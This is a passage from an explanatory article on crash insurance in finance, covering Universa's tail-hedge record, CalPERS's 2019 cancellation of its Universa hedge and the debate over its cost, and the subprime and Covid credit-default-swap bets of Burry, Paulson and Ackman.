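The sell-off of April 2025 was much faster. The S&P 500 fell about 12% in four trading days after President Trump announced new tariffs, then recovered almost all of it by the end of the month. Hedgeweek reports that Universa made about 100% on capital in April, according to an investor cited by Reuters. Spitznagel declined to confirm the figure. If "capital" meant what it did in March 2020, the gain was worth about a third of one percent of the protected portfolio, enough to pay for about ten weeks of protection at Universa's stated cost. If it meant the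 2% stake in the 2023 model, the gain was worth 2% of the portfolio, enough to pay for fourteen months.

Universa did not need to predict that sell-off. A few days before the tariffs, Spitznagel told Fortune that the decline in stocks up to then was a "head fake" and that a "euphoric high" was still to come (Ma, 2025, *‘Black Swan’ investor still sees a ‘euphoric high’ ahead*). He also predicted that the market would eventually crash by 80%. Stocks did rise, but the 80% crash has not happened. His record on timing is mixed, since he said in the April 2020 letter that the trouble was "far from over", two weeks after the index reached its low. By late November 2026 the index was more than two and a half times as high as when he wrote. But a client who kept both the shares and the hedge gained from that rise, less the premiums, regardless of Spitznagel's forecasts.

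AI stocks fell sharply several times in 2026, and hedge funds had some of their worst days since Covid. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) cites Goldman Sachs figures showing that several kinds of fund lost more than 0.8% at once on February 4, July 28 and October 15. South Korea's main share index fell more than 7% on October 15. The figures cover stock pickers and computer-driven funds, and Universa has not released results for any of the three days.

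Its index puts probably paid out little. The S&P 500 lost only 0.87% in October, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn't Escape the AI Slump in October*, because investors who sold AI stocks were buying healthcare companies and makers of household goods. Puts on a broad index do not protect against a crash confined to one part of it, so an investor who owned mostly AI stocks would have needed puts on those stocks.

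### How far one private record goes

Ari Bergmann, who runs the rival firm Penso Advisors, said in *You're Doing It Wrong* (Segal, 2020) that the industry was opaque and its claims should be judged over a full cycle, from after the 2008 crisis to Covid. Universa's long-run figures all start in early 2008, months before Lehman Brothers failed. Readers can use Brown's estimates to guess what those figures would be with a later start date.

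If the hedge cost 0.22% a month, a client who joined in January 2009 would have had a portfolio about 25% smaller by the end of 2019 than one who held only the index. The gain in early 2020 would have narrowed the gap to about 11%, or to about 2% if the hedge cost 1.7% a year. A client who joined at the start of 2019 would have been about 14% ahead after the same gain. Whether the hedge helped therefore depended on the starting date, and two crashes in twelve years account for nearly all the published advantage.

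The record is still better evidence than Empirica's. The numbers are net of fees, auditors have checked at least some of them, and Bloomberg concluded that they are not technically incorrect. If they are right, hedging with Universa made a stock portfolio grow faster from 2008 to 2020. Spitznagel argues that a hedge can do this even if it loses money on average, and Universa's seems to have made money on average.

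That would support Taleb's claim that the market sells tail options too cheaply, if the profit came from the options being underpriced. But Universa sells options as well as buying them, and Spitznagel would not confirm that out-of-the-money options produced the 4,144%, as Risk's *How to trade like the investor who made $1bn in a day* reports. Without seeing the trades, outsiders can't tell whether the profit came from underpriced options, skilful trading, or starting just before 2008. On Brown's figures, buyers would need a pair of crashes like those of 2008 and 2020 at least once every twenty-five years to break even. The portfolio's growth would have benefited even if the pair came only about once every thirty years, because the payouts came when stocks were down.

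The public has also seen the record only at times Universa chose. According to Institutional Investor, Universa normally writes to clients about its performance once a decade, but Spitznagel made an exception in April 2020 because of the extraordinary events of March. Managers who did badly buying crash insurance over the same years had no reason to send such a letter.

Spitznagel himself gave Segal a reason to doubt that others could repeat the results. He said that "Universa's success comes because people don't believe it works" and that otherwise the firm would have no business. If many large investors bought the same protection, sellers would charge more for it.

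## The pension fund that cancelled its crash hedge

The California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), the largest pension fund in the United States, bought crash protection from Universa and gave it up weeks before it would have paid out. At the start of 2020, CalPERS had roughly $400 billion, about half of it in stocks, and aimed to earn 7% a year. If it earns less over time, taxpayers may have to make up the difference.

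### From hiring to cancellation

CalPERS lost 23% in a year during the financial crisis and had to sell stocks near the bottom. Ted Eliopoulos, who later became its chief investment officer, did not want to repeat that. According to Segal, Eliopoulos heard Taleb speak, and his staff began talking to Universa in 2016. In August 2017 the fund hired Universa and LongTail Alpha and started a small hedging programme of its own.

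Bloomberg's *Calpers Missed a $1 Billion Payday by Scrapping Market Hedge* reports that the hedges quadrupled in size over two years. At its peak, Universa's hedge protected about $5 billion of the fund's $200 billion in stocks. Eliopoulos planned to eventually protect about a tenth of the stocks, but he left in late 2018.

His successor, Ben Meng, arrived in January 2019 and reviewed every strategy that made the fund's holdings differ from its benchmarks. Several of his staff argued for keeping the hedges. In October 2019 he gave Universa notice, and by January its positions were gone. LongTail persuaded him to wait, so its hedge lasted until March 31, 2020. Institutional Investor reported that it paid out between $150 million and $175 million, while Bloomberg reported several hundred million.

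Both reports put the payout that CalPERS missed from Universa at more than $1 billion, citing unnamed people who knew the programme. Universa's published results imply a lower figure, since the hedge in its model portfolio gained about 12.4% of the protected amount in March, or $620 million on $5 billion. CalPERS may have had a more aggressive hedge than the model, or the sources may have used the hedge's value at the market's low.

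A $1 billion payout is 0.25% of a $400 billion fund. CalPERS has to earn that much every 13 days to reach its 7% target. If its stocks fell by a fifth, it would lose $40 billion, and the payout would replace one-fortieth of that. But the payout would have been large by the standards of the investment office. CalPERS calculated that all its departures from its benchmarks added 0.38% in the year to June 2020, and the hedge alone would have added about two-thirds as much on top of that.

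### Four estimates of the cost

Investors measure small costs in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. Bloomberg reports that CalPERS put the cost of the hedges in the year to June 2019 at 4 basis points of the whole fund, or about $140 million, including $25.7 million in management fees. Wilshire, the board's consultant, estimated 3.1 basis points in a performance report for CalPERS. Meng gave a figure of 7 basis points in April 2020, according to the transcript in CalPERS's *Board of Administration Investment Committee Open Session* (2020). The table converts each estimate into dollars and compares it with the $5 billion of protected stocks and the missed $1 billion.

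| Estimate | Share of the whole fund | Cost in a year | Share of $5 billion protected | Years of cost that $1 billion repays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilshire | 0.031% | $115 million | 2.3% | 9 |
| Bloomberg | 0.04% | $140 million | 2.8% | 7 |
| Institutional Investor, outside managers only | 0.05% | $185 million | 3.7% | 5 |
| Meng | 0.07% | $260 million | 5.2% | 4 |

The percentages of the protected amount are rough, because the $5 billion was a peak and LongTail protected an unknown amount on top of it. Still, the estimates are the most important part of the dispute. For the hedge to break even, a crash like that of March 2020 had to come about once in nine years if Wilshire was right, and once in four if Meng was.

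### Meng's defence

Meng explained the cancellation to the investment committee by video on April 20, 2020. He said that options-based hedges cost 3% to 5% of the protected amount each year, which would use up more than half of the 6% or 7% return he expected from stocks. The hedge covered only about one-fortieth of the fund's stocks, so this objection was weaker than it would have been if the fund had hedged them all. Meng also did not say how many crashes he had assumed in estimating the cost.

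He also argued that the options market was too thin for a fund this large. Before the decision, Wilshire's Andrew Junkin had similarly told the board that $180 billion of stocks was too much to hedge. Even if sellers had not raised their prices, protecting all $200 billion at Bloomberg's cost would have taken about $5.6 billion a year, a fifth of what the fund needed to earn. In April 2020 Universa was protecting only about $6 billion for all its clients combined. Meng was probably right about scale, which is a reason to expect little from the hedge, but a small hedge can still be worth its price.

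Meng's third argument was that CalPERS had better protection. Since mid-2018 it had kept about 15% of its money in shares that tend to move less than the market and 10% in long-term US government bonds. He said these holdings had reduced the fund's losses by more than $11 billion between February 21 and March 23, although he conceded that the bonds had helped less than he expected.

The $11 billion impressed the board. Its president, Henry Jones, said he had been worried about the missed billion until he learned of the $11 billion. But CalPERS already held these shares and bonds alongside the hedge, and cancelling the hedge did nothing to pay for them, so the fund could have had both benefits. The shares and bonds were worth about $92 billion in mid-2019, while the options were worth around $200 million.

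His best argument was that the fund had become better able to sit out a crash, so it needed the insurance much less. An investor needs a payout in a crash mainly to avoid selling stocks at the bottom. In an August 2019 meeting transcribed by CalPERS (2019), Eric Baggesen, a senior investment manager, explained why the fund had been forced to sell in 2008. It had almost $40 billion at stake in a programme that lent out its securities, and it had promised another $40 billion to $50 billion to private funds. Unsure that it could meet these obligations, it cut its risk and raised too much cash, and then missed part of the recovery. By 2019 the lending exposure was down to about $15 billion and the commitments to private funds had roughly halved. Meng had also centralised control of the fund's cash.

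Meng even said that if he had known Covid was coming, he would still have cancelled the options and bet against stocks directly. That would have been cheaper with perfect foresight, but people buy insurance because they don't know what is coming.

### An 82% loss that cost 0.03%

Wilshire's report for the year to June 2019 lists the hedges on a single line, with a return of −82.1%. According to a footnote, they made up only 0.038% of the fund on average, so they lowered its return by about 0.031 percentage points. In the same year, the fund's property, forests and infrastructure returned 3.7%, well short of their benchmark. That shortfall cost the fund 0.34 percentage points, eleven times as much as the hedges did, but a reader looking only at the returns would have worried about the hedges.

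Junkin tried to prevent this at the August 2019 meeting. "Remember what those are there for," he told the board. He said that one day the market might fall sharply, the hedges might be up 1,000%, and somebody would then ask why the fund hadn't bought more.

Institutional Investor's sources say that CalPERS compared the hedges with the same benchmark as the rest of the fund. An insurance policy measured that way falls short in every year when stocks rise. Institutional Investor's *CalPERS CIO Called Out By Ex Head of Tail Risk Program* describes a letter to clients in which Universa made the same complaint. Ron Lagnado, who wrote the letter, had set up the hedges at CalPERS and had just joined Universa. He wrote that the only fair test is whether a hedge makes the whole portfolio grow faster.

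Lagnado then compared Universa's model portfolio with a conventional mix of 60% stocks and 40% bonds. Over twelve years the model portfolio beat the S&P 500, while the conventional mix grew one percentage point a year more slowly than the index. He was right about the test, but we can learn little about CalPERS from this comparison. Like Universa's other long-run figures, it starts just before the 2008 payout, and CalPERS would never have put 97% of its money in stocks, as the model portfolio did.

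Meng also said that nobody should judge one strategy apart from the whole portfolio. Yet he used the hedge's market value to explain why he had not told the board about the cancellation. His review had moved $60 billion, and he considered the hedge too small to report because it was only $150 million of that, or a quarter of a percent. An option's market value in a calm year is a poor guide to its importance, since this one would have paid at least four times as much in March, and perhaps seven.

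Taleb replied in a video that protection has to be weighed against what it cost in earlier years. He estimated, "back-of-the-envelope", that Meng's alternatives had lost about $30 billion in the year before the crash, which makes the $11 billion look like a bad trade. Naked Capitalism, a blog that has long criticised the fund, subtracted the $11 billion from the $30 billion in *Taleb Questions CalPERS' Ben Meng's Competence and Honesty* (2020) and reported a net loss of $19 billion.

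The principle is sound, but the $30 billion figure looks far too high. US stocks rose 31% in 2019, according to a consultant's report for CalPERS. For $92 billion of low-volatility shares and government bonds to fall $30 billion behind, they would have had to trail US stocks by 33 percentage points, and so lose money. In the year to June 2019, the shares gained 13.4% and the bonds 10.5%. Taleb may have been counting all the fund's bonds, most of which CalPERS would have owned anyway.

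### Who should buy and who should sell

Meng told the committee that research supported him. He cited Ilmanen, whose evidence mostly concerns options closer to the market price than Universa's, and *Who Should Hedge Tail Risk?* (Litterman, 2011), which appeared in the *Financial Analysts Journal* when Robert Litterman was its executive editor. Meng concluded from them that buying options as permanent crash insurance does not pay for a large institution with a long horizon and little debt. In a later talk, Litterman (2013) listed who should sell the insurance as well as who should buy it.

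The argument for long-term investors selling crash insurance is that they can bear a crash most easily. A crash hits nearly everyone at once, so somebody has to end up with the loss, and an investor who can wait for prices to recover should charge the least for taking it on. In *Chasing Your Own Tail (Risk)*, written for AQR, Nielsen and Villalon conclude that investors who tolerate risk well should arguably sell crash insurance, because anyone who buys it permanently should expect to lose money.

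Under the growth condition for a losing hedge, the average loss worth accepting is at most the share of wealth that a crash destroys. Suppose that stocks fall 30%.

| Investor | Wealth left after the crash | Largest average loss worth accepting on the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Half in stocks, half in assets that hold their value | 85% | 15% |
| All in stocks | 70% | 30% |
| All in stocks, with as much again borrowed to buy more | 40% | 60% |

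CalPERS was closest to the top row, although its property and private companies would also lose value in a crash. Universa's model portfolio is close to the middle row. The hedge was therefore worth less to CalPERS than to the investor in Universa's letters, which supports Meng's conclusion better than the reasons he gave. The natural buyer is an investor in the bottom row, whose lender can force a sale before prices recover. *Tail Risk Management* (2019), by Meketa Investment Group, which also advised CalPERS, adds a second group of buyers: institutions that live off their investments and can't afford a large loss even for a year or two.

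A pension fund isn't clearly suited to selling crash protection either. CalPERS will be paying pensions for decades, but the cities and agencies that contribute to it have yearly budgets, and a crash can raise their bills just as their tax revenue falls. In 2008 the fund had to sell assets despite its long horizon. In the year to June 2019, its tiny trial of selling volatility lost 38%. A larger programme would have lost heavily in March 2020, and the board, which had struggled to explain a missed gain, would have had to explain a loss. The reward for selling may also be small, since the excess cost of S&P 500 options seems to have disappeared after about 2010.

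The investors best placed to sell crash protection are probably those with no debts and no payments due for many years. CalPERS had little reason to buy or sell much of it.

### Judging the decision without the crash

Meng warned against "resulting bias", the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. He had a point, because an investor can be right to cancel a hedge and still see a crash soon afterwards. If crashes come once in ten years on average, the chance that one starts within three months of the cancellation is between 2% and 3%.

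But he judged the alternatives by a single month, while asking for the options to be judged over the long run. On a webcast five days before the committee meeting, he said that the alternatives had "turned out to be better alternatives in the recent market rout", according to Bloomberg's *Calpers CIO Says His Hedges Worked Better Than Taleb’s*.

The arguments for cancelling the hedge in October 2019 were that it was small and hard to enlarge, that the fund's cash position had improved, and that buying puts had earned poor returns over the long run. The arguments for keeping it were that it cost little relative to the whole fund and that Universa had a good record, although most of that came from 2008. There were also warnings about the economy. Junkin had told the board in August that a New York Federal Reserve model put the chance of a recession at 31%, a level that only once in fifty years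 had not been followed by a recession. This was little help with timing, since US stocks rose another 9% in the last quarter of 2019.

On this evidence, cancelling the hedge was defensible. It covered one-fortieth of the fund's stocks, too little to change what the fund could pay its pensioners, so the serious options were to enlarge it, as Eliopoulos had planned, or to stop. The way Meng decided is harder to defend, because Segal reports that Meng never spoke to anyone at Universa about the strategy or about cancelling it.

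The programme would have made money up to March 2020 if he had kept it. If it cost half as much in its first year, when it was small, as in the year to June 2019, and then continued at the full rate, the total cost would have been between $260 million and $580 million, depending on whose estimate is right. With $1 billion from Universa and about $160 million from LongTail, CalPERS would have been $580 million to $900 million ahead. If Universa had paid only $620 million, the gain would still have been at least $200 million. Instead, CalPERS probably lost between $100 million and $400 million, or less if Bloomberg's higher figure for LongTail is right.

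The answer would be less clear if the programme had continued. No crash of that size has come since. At the same scale and cost, the hedges would have cost another $780 million to $1.7 billion by late 2026, not counting any payout from the short sell-off of April 2025. CalPERS would still be slightly ahead on Wilshire's estimate of the cost, but more than $1 billion behind on Meng's.

### Why institutions drop these hedges

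Spitznagel told Segal that he had seen such cancellations many times. One cause is that the cost of a hedge is visible, while the cost of the alternatives usually isn't. CalPERS sold about $15 billion of stocks before the US election of November 2016 because it feared a fall. In the three years to June 2019, its stocks returned 12.3% a year and its bonds 3.3%. At those rates, moving $15 billion from stocks to bonds would have cost about $4.7 billion. The accounts didn't record this cost, which was several times the missed payout.

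Karyn Williams, a former chief investment officer of Farmers Insurance, told Segal that a hedge looks like a drag on returns most of the time. Some managers have changed their strategies to reduce the cost or even to show gains in rising markets. These changes make the hedge easier to keep but can weaken its protection.

Chief investment officers also change more often than markets crash. Eliopoulos left about sixteen months after buying the hedge, and Meng left in August 2020 after nineteen months. A new officer inherits the cost of a predecessor's insurance and has little to gain from defending it. CalPERS had also classified the hedges as active risk (bets intended to beat a benchmark) and grouped them with outside managers who had done badly. In *Trust Level Portfolio Management Program Review*, Kazemi and Toth (2019) of Wilshire welcomed Meng's review of all such bets and noted that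 skilled outside managers were hard to find. One of Institutional Investor's sources thought the hedge had been cancelled as part of a purge of outside managers.

Nobody had prepared the board for the result. On March 18, 2020, during the crash, board member Margaret Brown asked how the fund's "left-tail investments" were doing. Meng answered that most were performing as anticipated, according to CalPERS's *March 18 2020 Board of Administration Open* (2020). Universa's hedge had ended two months earlier. Meng later said he had understood the question to be about the fund's protection in general, and had not mentioned the cancellation because the last positions were still being sold. Retirees wrote in to accuse him of misleading the board, but most board members defended him. One of them, Jason Perez, had asked the consultants to judge the decision to cancel without considering what happened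 afterward, and they told him it was prudent.

CalPERS is now adopting a "total portfolio approach", which gives the whole fund one risk budget instead of a separate target for each type of asset. In principle, a hedge would then be judged by its effect on the whole fund, as both sides claimed to want. In the RealClearMarkets opinion piece *Rearranging the Deck Chairs on CalPERS $500 Billion Ship* (2026), an adviser to large investors supports the idea but doubts that CalPERS has the discipline to carry it out.

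## Crash bets timed to one event: subprime mortgages in 2007 and Covid in 2020

CalPERS bought its crash hedge without a view on when the next crash would come, but some of the most profitable crash bets on record came from buyers who had one. Michael Burry and John Paulson bought insurance on American mortgages in 2005 and 2006 because they thought its price was far too low. Bill Ackman bought insurance on company debt in early 2020 because he expected Covid to frighten lenders. Unlike Universa's clients, none of them meant to keep paying premiums indefinitely.

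### Insurance on somebody else's debt

All three used credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default. The buyer pays a yearly premium, quoted as a percentage of the debt insured, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower fails to repay. The buyer doesn't have to own the debt. According to Living Economics, the seller doesn't have to keep reserves as an ordinary insurer does, so the buyer also risks the seller being unable to pay.

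In the mortgage boom, banks bundled thousands of home loans into a pool and sold slices of it as bonds. Losses on the loans hit the lowest slice first, then the ones above it. In his testimony to Congress, *Statement of John Paulson*, Paulson (2008) gave the example of a $2.5 billion pool of subprime loans, which are loans to people with poor credit. Holders of the slice rated BBB would lose nothing until losses reached 5.6% of the pool, but the slice was so thin that losses of 7% would wipe it out. If lenders recovered half of each bad loan, defaults on just 14% of the loans would cause losses that large.

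Investors in the BBB slice earned 1.35 percentage points a year above a benchmark interest rate for bearing this risk, and insuring against it would have cost roughly the same. Living Economics puts Paulson's cost at $1 a year for every $100 covered.

### The break-even chance

Suppose that insurance on $100 million of these bonds costs $1 million a year, and that the bonds lose half their value in a housing crash. The seller then pays $50 million, or 50 times the yearly premium. If p is the chance of a crash in any one year, the bet makes money on average when

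p × 50 > 1, that is, when p > 2%

| Chance of a crash each year | Average payout per $1 million of premium | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 million | −$0.5 million |
| 2% | $1 million | nothing |
| 5% | $2.5 million | +$1.5 million |
| 20% | $10 million | +$9 million |

Burry thought a crash was almost certain within about two years. Somebody who thought the chance was only 50% would have paid at most $2 million over that time for an average payout of $25 million. Even at a 5% chance, the average payout would have been $2.5 million. The bet makes money on average at either probability, so a buyer doesn't need to justify it as a hedge that loses money on average but protects a portfolio.

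Even at a 5% chance a year, a buyer following Kelly's rule would spend only about 3% of their wealth on premiums. The buyer also has to be right that the market's estimate is wrong, a claim the owner of a permanent hedge doesn't have to make.

At least one seller also had doubts about the price. Gene Park worked at AIG, an insurance company that had sold a great deal of this protection. He told the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) that he had no opinion on whether a train was coming, only that he was "not getting paid enough to stand on these tracks", as quoted in *The Madness*, a chapter of its report. By February 2006 he and his colleagues had persuaded AIG to stop writing new contracts of this kind, although it still completed deals already under way. A banker at another firm told him that others would take AIG's place.

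### Burry's two years

Burry was a doctor who had left medicine to run a hedge fund, Scion Capital. In *Missteps to Mayhem* (Burry, 2011), a lecture at his old medical school, he described reading the documents that issuers of mortgage bonds had to file. By the summer of 2005, loans on which the borrower at first paid only interest often made up more than 40% of a subprime pool, up from 10% a year earlier. Many loans also had a low "teaser" rate for the first two years, after which borrowers would have to pay much more or refinance, which depended on rising house prices. Burry concluded that the crisis would start no later than 2007, when most of the teaser rates would have run out.

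He also thought the insurance was priced too uniformly, since insuring the worst mortgage bonds cost no more than insuring better ones. Michael Lewis, whose book *The Big Short* made Burry famous, compared this to charging the same for flood insurance on a house in a valley as on one on a mountaintop, according to HuffPost's *Michael Burry*. Burry therefore chose his bonds one by one. In his first deals, he bought insurance from Deutsche Bank on six bonds, $10 million on each, according to a passage from Lewis reprinted in Isegoria's *Betting on the Blind Side* (2010).

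By February 2006 he had nearly finished buying, with insurance on about $1.8 billion of mortgage bonds and $6.6 billion of debt owed by companies exposed to housing, including AIG and the lender Countrywide. If the mortgage insurance cost between 1.35% and 2.45% a year, the rates on the two lowest BBB slices in Paulson's example, the premiums would have come to between $24 million and $44 million a year, a lot for a fund of several hundred million dollars.

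The insurance became cheaper during 2006, even though house prices had already begun to slip. Banks were packaging the sellers' side of these contracts into new bonds, which investors seeking income bought. The contracts that Burry owned fell in value on paper, and he argued with the banks over how much. In November 2006 he sent his clients a written explanation of the trade, which Market Folly republished in *Michael Burry & Scion Capital's Primer on Credit Default Swaps* (2010). The clients had invested with him as a stock picker, and many asked for their money back. Some threatened to sue.

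Burry put the mortgage contracts in a "side pocket", an account from which clients could not withdraw. To raise cash, he cut salaries, laid off staff and sold company insurance covering billions of dollars, much of it for less than a tenth of a cent per dollar covered. He believed these sales cost the fund billions in later gains. His clients had forced him to sell at a bad time, much as Niederhoffer's broker forced Niederhoffer to close his put positions.

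The mortgage insurance rose sharply in value from late June 2007, two years after the first trades. Burry (2010), in *I Saw a Looming Crisis, Why Not the Fed?*, wrote that he sold most of it in 2007, while still under pressure from clients. He auctioned the rest by early 2008 to banks that badly wanted protection, so he did not depend on the sellers being able to pay that autumn.

HuffPost reports that Scion gained 489% over its eight years. The S&P 500 returned just over 2% in the same period, according to a passage from Lewis on the blog Volatility Is Your Friend. The 489% includes Burry's earlier success with stocks, so it overstates what the housing bet alone earned. He closed the fund in 2008.

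### Paulson's shorter wait

Paulson, who ran a New York hedge fund, came to a similar view in 2005. He told the FCIC that his researchers had calculated the BBB slices would be worthless if house prices merely stopped rising. He placed the bet in a separate fund, launched in mid-2006 only for that purpose. Its investors knew what they were buying, which may be why they did not revolt as Burry's did.

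Paulson also started a year later. The fund lost money at first, and he added to the bet, saying it was "just a matter of waiting". By the end of 2006 the fund was up about 20%, and in February 2007 alone it rose by more than 60%, according to MoneyWeek's *The Wall Street investor who shorted subprime*. GuruFocus puts the fund's gain at 590% by the end of 2007, and a second fund's at 353%. His funds together made $15 billion that year, of which Paulson himself earned an estimated $3 billion to $4 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Trader Made Billions on Subprime*.

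The premium and the payout roughly fit the break-even example. Financial Advisor's *John Paulson on Frothy U.S. Housing Market* reports that Paulson effectively bet against more than $25 billion of mortgage securities. At a yearly premium of $1 per $100, a $25 billion bet would cost $250 million a year, and the $15 billion payout is 60 times that.

A fund can magnify such a bet by buying insurance on debt worth far more than the fund itself. With $100 million, it could insure $1.2 billion of bonds for an annual premium of 1%, or $12 million, and would lose that amount each year, less the interest on its cash. If the bonds then lost half their value, it would gain $600 million, or 600% of its starting money.

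Some of Paulson's edge came from helping to choose the securities he bet against, an influence that buyers of index puts don't have. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission charged Goldman Sachs with fraud for telling investors that an independent manager had selected the mortgage securities in one deal, when Paulson's firm had played a significant part in selecting them and was betting that they would fail. Goldman settled and acknowledged that its marketing material was incomplete.

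Other funds found a way to bet on a crash without losing money while they waited. Magnetar, a hedge fund, bought the riskiest slice of a mortgage deal, which paid a high income while borrowers kept up their payments, and bought insurance on other slices of the same deal. It could earn a little in good times and much more in a crash. The FCIC found this approach common among medium-sized hedge funds.

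### Ackman's three weeks

Ackman's firm, Pershing Square, owned large stakes in a few companies when Covid began to spread. He considered selling everything, according to Bloomberg's *Coronavirus Had Ackman Consider Liquidating Portfolio*. But he expected the companies to recover, so in late February and early March 2020 he bought credit default swaps on indices that cover the debt of many companies. Hedgeweek's *"Very negative" stance powered Pershing Square gains* puts the cost at $27 million and the gain at $2.6 billion, about 96 times as much.

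Ackman could profit without any company defaulting. A contract might insure debt for five years at 0.5% a year. If frightened lenders then push the price of new insurance up to 1.5%, the contract's owner is paying one percentage point a year less than new buyers, an advantage worth a little under 5% of the debt covered. On $50 billion of debt, the gain is about $2.4 billion, while three weeks of premium cost about $14 million. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how such a small outlay can produce a gain of Ackman's size.

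The ratio of 96 to 1 exaggerates how good the odds were. If the price had dropped from 0.5% to 0.4%, the same contracts would have lost about $240 million. A buyer who held them for five years without a default would have paid $1.25 billion. If the only possible outcomes were a $2.4 billion gain and a $240 million loss, the buyer would need about a one in eleven chance of success to break even, not one in 97. That is still a very good bet for someone who believed, as Ackman did, that efforts to contain the virus would seriously damage the economy. Pershing Square (2020) had told its investors on March 3 that the possible loss was limited and the possible gain many times larger, so the forecast was on record before most of the fall.

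Unlike Burry and Paulson, Ackman was also protecting shares he owned, and the bet helped him as a permanent hedge would. He began selling the contracts on March 12 and had put nearly all the gains into shares by March 18, days before the market's low. In the first half of 2020 the fund returned 28.9%, while the S&P 500 lost 3.1%, according to Pershing Square Holdings' *Letter to Shareholders* (2020).

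### Bets that nobody made a film about

These three trades became famous because they won, so they can't show how often such bets win. Suppose 100 funds each spend $1 million a year on insurance against a different disaster. Each disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, as the price implies, and each payout is $50 million. Over ten years, the funds would collect about twenty payouts, but as a group they would make roughly no profit.

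The evidence for Burry's skill goes beyond the payout. He wrote down his reasons in advance, named the year, and was right about how the crash would start. Luck alone would seldom produce all three. But he was right about one event, and his record would look the same whether the crash had been 30% or 90% likely.

Many others made the same bet. In *The Big Short*, Lewis lists eight other funds that saw the crash coming, most of which had heard the argument directly or indirectly from Greg Lippmann, a trader at Deutsche Bank. Lippmann told the FCIC that he had arranged such trades for dozens of hedge funds. Their successes were not independent, so they are closer to evidence of one good idea than of dozens.

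Foreseeing the subprime crash did not guarantee a profit. The Wall Street Journal (2007) reported that traders at Deutsche Bank and Morgan Stanley bet against subprime in 2007, but their firms lost essentially all of the gains by underestimating how far the market would fall.

The winners' later bets have a mixed record. The same newspaper named Kyle Bass's Hayman Capital among the firms that profited in 2007. In 2020 Bass started a fund that would make a huge gain if Hong Kong abandoned its currency's link to the dollar within eighteen months and lose everything if it did not. Hong Kong kept the link. Ackman placed a smaller bet against company debt in November 2020, and credit insurance became cheaper over the following months. Paulson's best-known later loss came in 2011, when one of his main funds lost about half its value after he bet on an American recovery.

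Burry posted the single word "Sell" on Twitter in January 2023 and admitted two months later that he had been wrong. By late November 2026 the S&P 500 was almost 80% higher. In November 2025 his firm disclosed puts on two of the leading AI stocks, the chipmaker Nvidia and the software company Palantir. He closed the firm that month and has since described his trades in a newsletter.

In mid-November 2026 he doubled his puts on the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index, and compared its October high to March 2000, when the dot-com bubble peaked, according to *Behold the Bull-Trap* (Tiarsmith, 2026). Ten days later he had sold all of those puts. The Chinese site JRJ (金融界) reports in *“大空头”突然转向* (2026) that he had kept puts only on Palantir and the insurer MetLife, and that put profits supplied much of his cash. He had also sold most of his options against Nvidia at a profit, according to the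 German report *Kasse gemacht* (2026), but planned to bet against the company again if its shares rose to about $200.

These trades made money, but the reports don't give the total he has spent betting against AI stocks since 2025. His profits from one month of falling prices can't show whether his bets have made money overall.

A fair count would start from a list of buyers drawn up before anyone knew the results, and would keep buyers who gave up or closed. It would include every crash bet each of them made, with the premiums paid, and count bets on the same event as one.

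How strongly a few wins suggest skill depends on how many bets the buyer made. Suppose prices imply a 2% chance of a payout each year, and a skilled buyer can find bets where the true chance is 10%. In ten separate one-year bets, the skilled buyer has a 26% chance of winning at least twice, while a buyer with no skill has less than a 2% chance. Two wins in ten would therefore be strong evidence of skill. But if the unskilled buyer made forty bets and the public heard of only ten, the chance of at least two wins among the forty would be 19%.
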